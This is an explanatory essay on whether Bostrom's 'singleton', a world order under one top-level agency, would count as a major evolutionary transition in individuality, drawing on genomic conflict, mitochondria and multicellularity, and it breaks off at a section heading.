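# The singleton as a major evolutionary transition in individuality

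## What a singleton is, and how evolution makes new individuals

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level, strong enough to prevent any threat to its supremacy. The term comes from the study of humanity's long-term future. It looks similar to what evolutionary biologists call a major transition, which is a change in the organisation of life or in the way its information passes from one generation to the next. In the best-studied transitions, living things that once reproduced alone became parts of a larger living thing. Genes became parts of genomes, cells became parts of bodies, and some insects became parts of colonies.

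A singleton might belong at the end of that series, since people or states would also be parts of something larger. That depends on whether bringing everyone on Earth under one top-level agency creates a new individual or only a government. Biologists have a fairly exact definition of "individual", and an agency could rule the whole planet without meeting that definition.

### One agency at the top

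Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with only one member, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). His top-level agency can prevent internal and external threats to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. Whether an agency is at the top level depends on who else is within reach. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other, but a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies nearby.

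Bostrom, a philosopher, counts a wide range of arrangements as singletons, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine that nothing else could threaten or thwart. Some of his examples have no ruler. If every sufficiently advanced culture came to hold the same basic values, those values and the people who hold them would together make up an "agency" in his broad sense. Another example is a moral code that tells its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow the code and can check on each other, outsiders lose by staying outside, so they adopt it for selfish reasons until everyone follows it. Bostrom calls this a singleton too if the code prescribes enough to coordinate behaviour across the world.

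He also stresses that a singleton could contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and that its inhabitants could decide how it acts. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise go almost unnoticed.

Bostrom argues that all these arrangements could solve global coordination problems. His examples are arms races, a wasteful race to colonise space, extreme inequality, and the possibility that evolution leads somewhere terrible. A singleton could avert that last danger by deliberately changing which traits bring reproductive success. This is the closest his note comes to biology, because bodies and insect colonies also change which traits help their parts reproduce. He thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because he sees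 a historical trend towards larger social units.

His definition is about power, though. It requires nothing in particular about ancestry, reproduction, or how the members would fare on their own, which are exactly the criteria biologists use to define a new individual.

### Which transitions make a new individual

Okasha (2022), in *The Major Transitions in Evolution—A Philosophy-of-Science Perspective*, traces the modern field to three books: Leo Buss's *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry's *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), and Richard Michod's *Darwinian Dynamics* (1999). Buss sought an evolutionary explanation for the organism itself, which biologists had tended to take for granted as the thing on which natural selection works. The organism needs explaining because an animal's body descends from cells that once lived alone and competed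 with one another. Buss wanted to know how selection for a property of the whole could overwhelm selection among its parts.

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry extended the subject to the entire history of life. Their original list had eight transitions, which *Early evolution without a tree of life* lists in order. The right-hand column below shows which of them, in Okasha's judgement, combined formerly free-living units into a new living unit.

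| Before | After | New unit made of old ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Molecules in compartments | Yes |
| Independent replicators | Chromosomes | Yes |
| RNA | DNA and protein | No |
| Prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus) | Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | Yes |
| Asexual populations | Sexual populations | No |
| Single-celled protists | Multicellular life | Yes |
| Solitary individuals | Colonies | Yes |
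| Primate societies | Human societies with language | No |

That column is mixed because the book itself describes major transitions in two ways. In the broad sense, a major transition is a change in how organisms store and transmit information, so DNA and language both qualify. In the narrower sense, a transition in individuality, things that could replicate independently beforehand can afterwards "replicate only as part of a larger whole". The parts may be close relatives, like the cells of a body, or come from different species, like the partners that formed the eukaryotic cell.

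Biologists still disagree about whether to keep both senses. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, calls the double definition "a feature rather than a bug", and he has a decent argument, since new individuals often needed new ways of passing on information. For example, a body can have different tissues only because a dividing cell passes on its type as well as its genes to its daughter cells. Okasha prefers the narrow sense. He finds talk of "the way in which genetic information is transmitted" murky, and he thinks biologists have a better chance of finding a general theory if the events on the list resemble one another. Herron (2020), in *What are the major transitions?*, agrees that the genetic code and human language should come off the list, and wants to add neglected events that do fit, which would give biologists a larger sample to generalise from.

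The narrow sense of "major transition" is the useful one for the singleton. In the broad sense, a world order could count as a major transition just because it came with a new medium for storing and sharing knowledge, which would leave open whether a new individual exists.

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) set two conditions for a completed transition. The parts must depend on each other so much that they can reproduce only within the group, and conflict inside the group must be so slight that biologists can treat the whole as one organism pursuing its own reproductive success. A group can meet one condition without the other. Social aphids have little conflict, but their breeding females can still reproduce without the soldiers. *Melipona* bees do depend on each other, but they also have conflict, with between 5 and 14% of individuals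 wastefully competing to become queens. West and colleagues count neither as a transition, and they judge that human societies fail both conditions.

Clarke (2014), in *Origins of evolutionary transitions*, describes a transition as a change in where selection happens. Before a transition, the small units differ in fitness (roughly, in how many offspring they leave) and pass those differences on. At the end of an ideal transition, all such differences are between the larger units rather than among the parts inside them, so crowding together is not enough for a transition. Clarke admits that real organisms almost never reach this ideal and that many lineages stay at some stable point along the way.

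Okasha similarly warns against assuming that there will be a "next" transition. A partly cooperative group may stay partly cooperative. He thinks the evidence does not settle whether evolution has any inherent tendency toward transitions. Multicellular life arose at least sixteen times by one estimate, but prokaryotes are still the most abundant living things on Earth, and the vast majority of their lineages have never gone through a transition.

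### Two kinds of individual

The choice between "individual" and "government" also bears on a distinction Godfrey-Smith makes in the chapter *Individuals*, between two ideas that people often treat as one when they talk about living things. A Darwinian individual is anything that reproduces and so can take part in evolution by natural selection. An organism, in his view, is a system of different parts that work together to keep the system going, using energy and materials from outside. Most familiar animals seem to be both. A gene is a Darwinian individual but not an organism, because it relies on a cell to copy it. An animal together with its gut bacteria may be an organism, because the combination works as a unit. But if the bacteria come from the surroundings rather than the parent, the combination does not reproduce as a unit, so it is not a Darwinian individual.

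So a singleton could in principle be an organism of sorts, maintaining itself indefinitely, and still leave no offspring. That would be a real finding, but a much weaker claim than saying that evolution had produced a new Darwinian individual, as it did with animals.

Okasha thinks that in a transition the former organisms stop being organisms and the new whole becomes one. For example, a mitochondrion, the structure that supplies a complex cell with energy, descends from a free-living bacterium, but nobody now calls it an organism. Under David Queller and Joan Strassmann's definition, no organism can have other organisms as parts. This rule fits mitochondria well, but it is a poor fit for honeybees because a bee certainly looks like an organism, even if the colony is one too. Okasha says we could drop the rule, deny that the colony has completed its transition, or treat being an organism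 as a matter of degree. He leans towards the last two.

Bostrom's non-monolithic singleton does not fit this account well. Its inhabitants could keep their own goals and lives, and it would still be a singleton. If the parts of a supposed organism were that independent, a biologist would suspect that the transition to a new individual had hardly started.

### Selection within groups and between them

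The central difficulty in any transition is that a part can often gain at the expense of the whole. Such defection can spread even when it leaves every group worse off. The standard tool for analyzing this problem is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 and extended to groups in 1972.

Two groups of ten can illustrate the equation. The first has eight cooperators and the second has two. Each member leaves 10 offspring, plus 5 times the share of cooperators in its group. Cooperators leave one fewer than the non-cooperators in their group.

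In the first group, a cooperator leaves 13 offspring and a defector leaves 14. In the second, a cooperator leaves 10 and a defector leaves 11. Because defectors leave more offspring in both groups, the share of cooperators falls from 80% to 78.8% in the first and from 20% to 18.5% in the second. Yet cooperators rise from 50% to 51.7% of the whole population, because the first group leaves 132 offspring, most of them cooperators, while the second leaves 108.

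Price's equation splits the overall change into two terms:

$$\Delta q = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W_s,\,q_s)}{\bar W} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(W_s\,\Delta q_s)}{\bar W}$$

Here $q$ is the share of cooperators in the whole population, $q_s$ is their share in group $s$, $W_s$ is the average fitness in that group, and $\bar W$ is the average fitness in the whole population. The first term is the change between groups. Its covariance is large when the more cooperative groups are also more productive. The second term is the average change within groups, with productive groups weighted more heavily.

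In the example the groups average 13.2 and 10.8 offspring per member, and the overall average is 12. Each group differs from the average by 1.2 in fitness and 0.3 in cooperation, so the covariance is 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, and dividing by 12 gives a between-group term of +0.030. Within the groups, 13.2 × (−0.0121) and 10.8 × (−0.0148) both come to −0.16, and dividing by 12 gives −0.013. The sum is +0.017, which is the rise from 50% to 51.7%.

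Now keep the payoffs and the ten cooperators, and change only who lives with whom.

| Cooperators in each group | Relatedness, *r* | Between-group term | Within-group term | Cooperators afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.021 | 47.9% |
| 8 and 2 | 0.36 | +0.030 | −0.013 | 51.7% |
| 10 and 0 | 1 | +0.083 | 0 | 58.3% |

If every group has the same mix of cooperators and defectors, selection between groups has no effect and cooperation declines. Full sorting puts cooperators and defectors in separate groups, so cooperators no longer lose out to defectors within their own group.

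The second column connects this accounting to kinship. Relatedness, written *r*, measures how much more likely two members of a group are to share a gene than two drawn at random from the population. When one group has eight cooperators and the other has two, two draws from the same group (the same member may come up twice) match 68% of the time, against 50% in the whole population, so *r* is (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.36. West and colleagues use William Hamilton's rule throughout, which says that cooperation spreads when *r* times the benefit exceeds the cost. One more cooperator adds 5 offspring to its group in all, at a cost of 1 to itself, so cooperation spreads here whenever *r* is above 0.2. Price's split and Hamilton's rule give the same answer in this example. Okasha cautions that biologists have not shown this for every model, and that two methods can give the same total while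 one of them describes the causes better.

One generation of success is not enough, because if the same two groups continue, defectors keep out-reproducing cooperators in each of them and cooperation eventually dies out. New groups have to form that bring cooperators together again. Many living things do this through a bottleneck, a stage at which the whole shrinks to one or a few parts. An animal that starts as a single fertilised egg has cells that are almost genetically identical, which puts it very near the bottom row of the table. If there is only one group, the between-group term in the equation is zero whatever its members do.

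The equation is known to be a weak guide to causes. Michod, in *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, gives the example of a herd of deer that vary in running speed. If the herd is divided into groups at random, some groups will be faster than others by chance. If fast deer survive better, the faster groups will do better too, and the between-group term will be positive, even though no deer's speed helps or harms any other deer. It would be a mistake to take that positive term as proof that a new individual is forming. The same mistake is easy to make with human groups, because a country may thrive simply because it happens to contain many capable people.

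Michod and his colleague Deborah Shelton propose looking instead at counterfactual fitness, the fitness a part would have if it left the group. A fast deer is just as fast outside its herd, but a cell of a complex animal may do very well inside the body and be unable to survive and reproduce outside it. As a transition proceeds, fitness inside the group can stay high while counterfactual fitness drops to zero, so the gap between them is a rough gauge of how far the transition has gone. This approach assumes that only group-level selection can make a part worse at living alone, and Michod says the method needs more work.

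He also separates two meanings of a "successful" group. In the worked example, a group succeeds when its members leave many offspring, and its fitness is the average of theirs. A body can also succeed in a second sense, by making other bodies. Once features such as a line of cells reserved for reproduction evolve, the body's success no longer equals the average success of its cells. Michod and others describe a transition in individuality as the change from groups that only affect their members' reproduction to groups that reproduce as groups.

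### Five tests

These definitions yield five questions that apply to a cell, a beehive, an empire or a singleton alike.

1. Were the parts once independent? A transition joins things that used to live and reproduce on their own. Okasha leaves out tissues and organs for this reason: they arose by specialisation inside bodies that already existed, and no free-living liver ever joined a body.

2. What do the parts gain by joining? West and colleagues mention escape from predators, shared defence of a nest, and cheaper care of the young, and partners from different species can each supply what the other lacks. The gain has to be there early on. Natural selection has no foresight, so a benefit that would appear only after the transition is complete cannot start it.

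3. What restrains defection? High relatedness can remove most of the motive. Policing can remove the profit, as when honeybee workers destroy eggs that other workers have laid. A shared fate can do it too, if a part can leave more descendants only by helping the whole to leave more.

4. Does the whole reproduce among rivals? Selection between wholes needs several of them, which must differ, pass on their differences, and leave unequal numbers of offspring. Without this there may still be an organism in Godfrey-Smith's self-maintaining sense, but there is no new Darwinian individual.

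5. Can a part still live alone? This is Michod's counterfactual fitness put as a plain question, and it is also the mutual dependence that West and colleagues require. For a person or a state, living alone has to include reproducing or persisting outside the group, since mere survival for a while proves little.

A capable government could bring its members large gains and keep defection low, which would make it much like a body in those respects. The two differ in whether they have offspring that compete with the offspring of others, and in what happens to their members when they leave.

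## Genomes and complex cells: cooperation between unrelated partners

Relatedness sustained cooperation in the example of the two groups, but some of the oldest transitions joined unrelated partners. The genes on a chromosome descend from separate replicators, and the complex cell descends from at least two different microbes. A world order would also have to hold together mostly unrelated people and states, so these cases may be a better guide to it than a body or a beehive.

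### Fraternal and egalitarian transitions

David Queller divides transitions in individuality into fraternal and egalitarian ones. In a fraternal transition, relatives stay together, as an animal's cells do after the egg divides. In an egalitarian transition, dissimilar partners, often from different species, join together. According to *Evolutionary Connectionism*, fraternal groups benefit mainly from economies of scale, while egalitarian partners benefit because each supplies something the other lacks.

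Fraternal and egalitarian transitions also differ in which members reproduce. A skin cell can give up reproduction because eggs and sperm carry copies of its genes. Queller (2000), in *Relatedness and the fraternal major transitions*, argues that high relatedness made this division of labour possible in both animals and insect colonies. The partners in an egalitarian transition are unrelated, so each continues to reproduce. If mitochondria stopped reproducing, no other part of the cell would pass on their genes.

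Okasha concludes that kin selection cannot explain these mergers. The explanation has to start with what the partners could do together that neither could do alone. But as long as both partners reproduce, either could leave more descendants at the other's expense. Genomes and complex cells limit this mainly through rules about which parts get into the next generation.

### The fair lottery in the genome

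Separate genes in an early cell could compete to replicate fastest. Chromosomes ended much of this competition, because a cell copies a whole chromosome once per division and a gene cannot easily replicate more often than its neighbours.

Sex then created a new conflict between gene copies. Most animals and plants carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, but each egg or sperm receives only one. Meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, normally gives each copy a 50% chance of being passed on. Because this share is fixed, a copy can leave more descendants only if the whole organism has more offspring, whether or not the two copies are related.

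Some genes, called segregation distorters or meiotic drivers, break the rule. The best-known example in mammals is the *t* haplotype of the house mouse, a block of linked genes on chromosome 17. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* describes how it works. A male with one *t* copy and one normal copy makes equal numbers of both kinds of sperm, but the *t* genes produce a poison and an antidote, and the poison cripples only the normal sperm's tails. Such males can pass *t* to as many as 99% of their offspring. Four inversions (stretches of DNA that run backwards compared with the normal chromosome) keep the *t* genes together when chromosomes exchange pieces.

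*Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports that in laboratory crosses, males with one *t* copy, mated to normal females, passed it to 89.7% of 175 offspring. Females with one copy passed it to 51.8% of 203 offspring, which is not statistically different from 50%.

With an advantage like that, *t* ought to take over. But most versions of it are lethal to a mouse that inherits two copies, and the crosses produced no such pups. A short calculation shows how much this holds *t* back. Suppose that mice mate at random, that every pup with two copies dies, and that carriers are otherwise as healthy as other mice. If males pass on *t* at rate *m* and females at 50%, the share of adults carrying it settles at

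$$H = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{m} - 1}$$

For *m* = 0.897 this gives 66%. Yet *Two isoforms of the RAC-specific guanine nucleotide exchange factor TIAM2 act oppositely* reports that only about 10% of wild house mice carry *t*, so something else must also be keeping it rare. Competition between males may be one cause. Female mice often mate with several males, and a male with half his sperm impaired is likely to do badly against a normal rival.

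So *t* has an advantage inside the male that carries it but is at a disadvantage in the competition between mice. Biologists think it has still persisted for 1.5 to 2 million years. Larracuente, Gould and Dyer (2026) write in *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* that such elements once looked like oddities but now turn up across the tree of life. Their wide distribution makes it harder to explain why organisms work as well as they do.

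### The parliament of genes

Egbert Leigh offered an explanation in 1971. A distorter benefits itself and any genes close enough on the chromosome to be inherited with it. The organism's unlinked genes share the harm, such as fewer or weaker offspring, but not the extra transmission. A mutation in any of them that silences the distorter can therefore spread.

Leigh compared this to a parliament in which the many losers outvote the few winners. The comparison is a bit misleading because selection acts on each gene separately. A majority helps because it provides more places where a useful mutation can occur.

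Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, worked out when suppression should succeed. They modelled distorters that gain by changing some trait of the organism, such as the ratio of sons to daughters. In a parent with one copy, the distorter gets into (1 + *t*)/2 of the offspring instead of half, where *t* is now a number measuring the bias. It also costs the parent a fraction *c* of its offspring. The distorter spreads when it gains more offspring than it loses:

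$$c < t(1-c)$$

A suppressor that itself reduces the number of offspring by a fraction *s* spreads when this loss is smaller than the damage it prevents (*s* < *c*).

In one of their illustrations, *s* is 0.15. On the curves they chose, a mild distorter might get into 59% of offspring and reduce its carrier's number of offspring by 8%. It spreads, and no suppressor follows, because suppression would reduce fitness more than the distortion does. A stronger distorter might get into 67% of offspring and reduce their number by 23%. It also spreads, but suppression now does less harm than the distortion, so a suppressor spreads too. Once the suppressor is common, carrying the distorter reduces fitness through suppression and brings no extra transmission, so the distorter dies out.

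Stronger distorters also usually disappear faster. Distorters tend to become stronger, because a version that biases transmission more can displace a milder one until the extra harm outweighs the extra gain. Selection therefore tends to push them into the range where suppression has a net benefit. Real suppressors probably reduce fitness by much less than 15%. One in fruit flies destroys the distorter's RNA before the cell can make protein from it, and Scott and West think this has a negligible effect on fitness.

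This all assumes that a suitable suppressor turns up. To drop that assumption, Scott and West used Leigh's terms "cabal", for all the genes that would gain from a particular distortion, and "commonwealth", for the rest. If the cabal is a fraction $\theta$ of the genome, and new distorters and suppressors arise at equal rates per gene, the average distortion over a long period is roughly

$$k\,\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$$

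where *k* is the effect of an unsuppressed distorter. In women, the genes that would gain from a surplus of daughters are those on the X chromosomes and those outside the nucleus, about 4% of the total. The formula then gives an average distortion of about 4% of *k*. Genome size drops out, because a larger genome produces more distorters and more suppressors in the same proportion. The formula is less reliable for very large cabals, where several distorters often circulate at once.

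Evidence from fruit flies fits the model fairly well. Some X chromosomes carry genes that kill Y-bearing sperm, which leaves the male with mostly daughters. In most species with such a gene, biologists have found suppressors on both the Y and the ordinary chromosomes. Crosses between species can produce badly skewed sex ratios, apparently because they separate an old sperm-killing gene from the suppressor that had masked its effect.

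The model does not cover the *t* haplotype, though. Scott and West exclude drivers that win only by disabling rival sperm, because such a driver gains nothing from harming the organism and would also benefit from reducing that harm. They also claim only that drivers are usually suppressed. *Ancient gene drives* describes drivers that have stayed at stable intermediate frequencies in wild populations, potentially for hundreds of thousands of years.

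### How a bacterium became part of a cell

After another cell engulfed the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, many of the bacterium's genes disappeared or moved into the nucleus. Cells now make most mitochondrial proteins from nuclear genes and move them into the mitochondrion. *Mutations in nuclear genes encoding mitochondrial ribosome proteins restore pollen fertility* explains that even the machinery of respiration uses proteins from both genomes. A mitochondrion therefore could not survive alone, so its counterfactual fitness is zero by Michod's measure.

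Genes that moved to the nucleus also stopped benefiting when one mitochondrion multiplied faster than others, because they now go through meiosis with the other nuclear genes. Genes that stayed in the mitochondria can still benefit this way, since a cell contains many copies of mitochondrial DNA and some may replicate faster than others.

If both parents contributed mitochondria, two unrelated lineages would compete inside every offspring, and the faster replicator could win even if it supplied less energy. In most animals and plants, only the mother passes on mitochondria, so those in an offspring are close relatives and displacing one another brings them little evolutionary benefit. Bourke (2023) credits this uniparental inheritance with resolving the conflict between nuclear and organelle genomes in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*.

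Uniparental inheritance may not have evolved for that reason. *Selection against heteroplasmy explains the evolution of uniparental inheritance of mitochondria* (2015) argues that in models of the older explanations, uniparental inheritance can spread but cannot completely replace inheritance from both parents under realistic assumptions. It proposes instead that selection acts against heteroplasmy itself, the mixture of different mitochondrial genomes. Whichever explanation is right, uniparental inheritance now keeps rival lineages apart.

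### Male-sterile plants

In plants, the conflict is not fully resolved, because inheritance through the mother creates a new one. Plants usually inherit mitochondria only from the egg, so a mitochondrial gene that stops a plant from making pollen loses nothing, and it gains if the plant puts the saved resources into seeds. Nuclear genes are passed on through both pollen and eggs, so they lose one of their two routes to the next generation when the plant stops making pollen.

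Botanists call the result cytoplasmic male sterility, and they have observed it in more than 150 plant species, according to *MutS HOMOLOG1 silencing mediates ORF220 substoichiometric shifting and causes male sterility*. The genes responsible are often made of pieces of older mitochondrial genes. As they spread, more plants become purely female and pollen becomes scarce. A nuclear gene that restores pollen then has a large advantage, because its carriers can fertilise these females. *In vivo functional analysis of a nuclear restorer PPR protein* describes this as an "intragenomic arms race" that has apparently lasted through much of the history of flowering plants.

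This is very close to Leigh's parliament, with the mitochondrial genes as the cabal, and it also leaves hidden distorters behind. *A Cryptic Cytoplasmic Male Sterility Unveils a Possible Gynodioecious Past for Arabidopsis* reports a concealed male sterility in thale cress, a small weed that geneticists use as a model plant. This suggests the species may once have had female plants alongside hermaphrodites, before nuclear genes restored the females' pollen.

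### Defective mitochondria in yeast

Biologists can watch mitochondria compete in baker's yeast because it can inherit them from both parents and can survive without respiration. Yeast cells that have lost the ability to respire form small colonies, so geneticists call them petites. *A positive role for yeast extrachromosomal rDNA circles?* reports that they arise at a rate of about 1%. When some petites mate with normal yeast, all of the offspring can inherit the defective mitochondrial DNA.

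Taylor, Zeyl and Cooke (2002), in *Conflicting levels of selection in the accumulation of mitochondrial defects*, used petites to set selection within cells against selection between cells. In their model, defective mitochondrial DNA has an advantage within a cell because it replicates faster. Selection between cells favors those that can respire. The team built strains whose cells contained both working and defective mitochondrial DNA, then grew them in populations of different effective sizes. In a small population, chance has more influence on which cells leave descendants, so selection between cells is weaker.

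The inability to respire evolved only in the small populations, as the model had predicted. As a control, the team tracked mitochondrial mutations that make yeast resistant to the antibiotic chloramphenicol. These mutations showed no tendency to become more or less common at any population size, so the result was not due simply to mitochondrial mutations building up in small cultures.

In terms of Price's equation, selection within cells favoured the defective mitochondrial DNA throughout, and selection between cells outweighed it only in large populations. The strains' inheritance rules were the same in every culture, but they did not suppress the defective DNA once competition between cells had weakened.

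Yeast cells do have some internal protection against defective mitochondrial DNA. When they carry both normal and defective copies, energy supply and membrane voltage drop near the defective ones. *Local mitochondrial physiology defined by mtDNA quality guides purifying selection* (2026) suggests that the drop may block the import of nuclear-made proteins that those copies need in order to replicate. If this is right, the transfer of genes to the nucleus also gave cells a form of policing, because a mitochondrion that works badly could not import these proteins. The mechanism in yeast is still uncertain, and such protection is not perfect in other species. *Inheritance bias of deletion-harbouring mtDNA in yeast* cites a mitochondrial variant in Australian starlings that has a moderate advantage inside cells but lowers the bird's fitness.

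### No part in command

The nucleus is a collection of thousands of genes, each of which has to go through meiosis like the others. It contains nearly all the cell's genes, supplies most of the mitochondrion's proteins, and is where restorers of pollen arise, but no single gene in it controls the others or determines which distorters are suppressed. Suppressors appear by mutation, in different places, and each usually works against one particular distorter.

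This is quite different from Bostrom's world dictatorship or superintelligent machine, and closest to his self-spreading moral code, which has no ruler either. But people can adopt a code because they foresee that outsiders will lose, and genes have no foresight. A suppressor spreads only if the organisms that carry it leave more offspring than those that don't, so the parliament of genes depends on competition between organisms, as the yeast did.

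Bourke points out that any transition can bring a new conflict. On his account, the first multicellular bodies avoided conflict between their cells partly because earlier transitions had already brought selfish genes and organelles under control. The cells were also clones, which gave them a much simpler reason to cooperate.

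## Multicellular bodies: how cells are kept in line, and cancer

Kinship explains why a skin cell can give up reproduction, but not how cells that once lived alone came to divide the work of surviving and reproducing, or how a body copes when a mutation makes one of its cells stop cooperating.

### From single cells to *Volvox*

In most multicellular lineages, the forms between a single cell and a complex body have died out. The volvocine green algae are an exception, according to *Genome sequencing of the multicellular alga Astrephomene provides insights into convergent evolution*. They range from *Chlamydomonas*, a single swimming cell, to *Volvox*, a ball of several thousand cells. These living species show which intermediate arrangements can survive, though they are not a line of ancestors. The counts below come from *Fossil-calibrated molecular clock data enable reconstruction of steps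 leading to differentiated multicellularity*.

| Alga | Cells | Cells that can reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| *Chlamydomonas* | 1 | 1 |
| *Astrephomene gubernaculifera* | 64 | about 60 |
| *Pleodorina californica* | 128 | more than 70 |
| *Volvox carteri* | 2,000–6,000 | about 8 |

Michod explains this series by splitting fitness into survival and reproduction. In these algae the two interfere, because a cell swims with whip-like flagella, and keeping them gets in the way of dividing. A lone cell has to both swim and divide, so it faces a trade-off over when to do each. In a group, a cell that keeps its flagella longer helps its neighbours swim but delays its own reproduction, so the trade-off becomes a form of altruism.

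If cells then specialise completely, the body cells cannot reproduce and the reproductive cells survive poorly alone. Both would have low fitness outside the group (low counterfactual fitness), but the group can do very well.

Whether a group of cells benefits from specialising depends on the shape of the trade-off between tasks. Suppose a group of two cells needs both survival and reproduction, so that its success is the total survival effort multiplied by the total reproductive effort. Two specialists, each contributing 1 to its own task, score 1 × 1 = 1. If a cell that does both tasks contributes only 0.3 to each, the trade-off is convex, and two such generalists do worse than the specialists, scoring 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If each generalist contributes 0.7 to each task, they score 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96 and do better than the specialists.

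*The evolution of convex trade-offs enables the transition towards multicellularity* describes a test in ten genetically uniform lines of the alga *Chlamydomonas* that lived alongside rotifers, which are microscopic predators. Within 500 generations the algae evolved heritable cell groups, and the trade-off in those groups was convex. This shows that the conditions for body cells can arise quickly, though not that body cells will evolve next.

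The genes that restrain reproduction in body cells may not have to be new. Single-celled algae cut back on reproduction to survive stress, and *The Genetics of Fitness Reorganization during the Transition to Multicellularity* (Grochau-Wright, Nedelcu and Michod, 2023) discusses the possibility that multicellular lineages reused the genes involved. On this view, a *Volvox* body cell permanently suppresses reproduction, as its single-celled ancestors did temporarily under stress.

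### Starting again from one cell

Most multicellular organisms pass through a single-cell bottleneck in every generation, which raises the relatedness among their cells. If each group starts from *N* cells picked at random from a large mixed population, relatedness (*r*) within a group is on average 1/*N*, so it is 1 for a single founder, 0.5 for two, and 0.1 for ten. With the payoffs in the example of the two groups of ten, cooperation spread when *r* was above 0.2, so it would spread in groups with up to four founders and decline in groups with six or more.

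A single-cell bottleneck cannot stop mutation. A defector cell that arises while the body is growing is surrounded by cooperators and may multiply at their expense. But if one of its descendants founds the next body, every cell in that body carries the mutation. The defectors then have no cooperators to exploit, the body works badly, and selection between bodies removes them. If several cells founded the body, the mutants could be passed on alongside cooperators and continue to exploit them.

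*Dictyostelium discoideum*, a soil amoeba that builds its body by gathering cells together, lacks this protection. The amoebae live alone and eat bacteria until they begin to starve. Then some 10,000 of them gather into a slug, crawl to a suitable spot and form a fruiting body. About 20% die to make a stalk, and the rest become spores at the top. If two clones (lineages of genetically identical cells) share a fruiting body, each gains by leaving the other to make the stalk.

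In 2011, Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues published an experiment in which they repeatedly mixed amoebae. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, 2023) describes the design. Kuzdzal-Fick's team started 24 lines from one clone. In each round they spread a million thoroughly mixed spores on a plate, let them grow and form fruiting bodies, and collected spores for the next round. Because of the mixing, a new cheating mutant would usually have cooperators for neighbours.

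After 31 rounds, or about 290 generations, 19 of the 24 lines cheated when mixed with their ancestor, producing more than their share of the spores. On average, 31% of the clones in a line could no longer form a fruiting body by themselves and could make spores only by exploiting others. In one line, 69% could not.

The non-fruiting mutants' advantage came from the multicellular stage, most likely from cheating, rather than from being better at eating bacteria. When Walker and colleagues evolved amoebae without a multicellular stage, non-fruiting mutants hardly increased. They also found 15 different mutations in a single gene, *grlG*, which would be unlikely unless selection had favoured losing it.

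Wild amoebae mostly share fruiting bodies with relatives, with an average relatedness of about 0.98. Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* (2011) reports that researchers had found no non-fruiting cheaters among more than 2,000 wild clones. To learn how often such mutants arise, the team kept 90 lines going for almost a thousand generations each, repeatedly restarting every line from one random amoeba so that selection had little chance to remove harmful mutations. No line lost the ability to fruit in roughly 90,000 total generations, so the rate of such mutations is very probably below 1 in 30,000 per generation.

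From this limit the team calculated that the descendants of a single amoeba could divide for 100 generations or more before cheating became a problem. Starting from one cell, just 45 doublings give about 35 trillion cells, roughly the number in a human body. Even a colony with as many cells as a blue whale would be safe. A real whale's tissues, however, renew themselves for decades and offer cells many more ways to defect.

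The *Dictyostelium* experiment had no matching set of lines that evolved at high relatedness. Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, made that comparison in the fungus *Neurospora crassa*, using one variant that could fuse with other individuals and one that could not. Cooperation stayed high in the variant that could not fuse, but it fell in every line of the variant that could, and spore yield there dropped threefold on average.

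Mixed and unmixed groups can also differ for reasons other than cheating. *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness in a social amoeba* followed eight *Dictyostelium* strains in twelve populations at high relatedness and twelve at low relatedness. Some strains fared differently in the two conditions, but cheating did not explain the difference. A clone's success in a mixture is therefore weak evidence of cheating without a check of where its cells end up.

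### Cells with no future of their own

As a further safeguard, many animals set aside a germ line early in development. These are the cells that will become eggs or sperm, and the rest of the body is the soma. A mutation in a liver cell may kill the animal, but the animal cannot pass it on to its offspring.

Godfrey-Smith calls the effect on the parts "de-Darwinization". Cells in a body still vary, divide and pass on their features, which is all that natural selection requires. But whether a cell has descendants in the next generation now depends mainly on whether it is in an ovary or a liver, and very little on how well it competes. The body has therefore largely replaced its cells as the Darwinian individual.

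Control over cells is a matter of degree. Plants form flowers from growing shoots, so a mutation in a shoot can still reach the seeds. Even animals make use of some competition among cells. During an infection, the immune cells whose antibodies bind best to the invader multiply fastest. An animal's liver cells leave no descendants in the next generation because a separate germ line produces the eggs and sperm. Bostrom's definition of a singleton places no similar limit on its members, so people under a world government could still have children.

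Michod's models suggest how a germ line could evolve. One gene makes cells cooperate or defect, and a second gene determines whether the group sets aside a germ line. In one example, cooperating cells turn into defectors with probability 0.003 per division, and defectors divide 10% faster. The soma divides for 40 units of time and the germ line for 5. Mutation alone would turn about 11% of cell lineages into defectors over 40 divisions, compared with 1.5% over 5, and the defectors' faster division widens the gap.

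Groups with a germ line therefore pass on more cooperators, and the gene for the germ line spreads along with them. In the model, cooperation rises from almost nothing to more than 90%. The heritability of group fitness, meaning how closely a group's success resembles its parent group's, rises from about 0.6 to nearly 1.

Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr object that the model assumes groups can already produce offspring groups, which is part of what needs explaining. Michod replies that at first some groups only produce more cells than others, and that true group reproduction comes later, as the germ line evolves. His reply is fair about heritability, but the model still starts every generation with cells sampled from earlier groups and doesn't explain how the first groups came to have a life cycle.

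### Cheats as seeds

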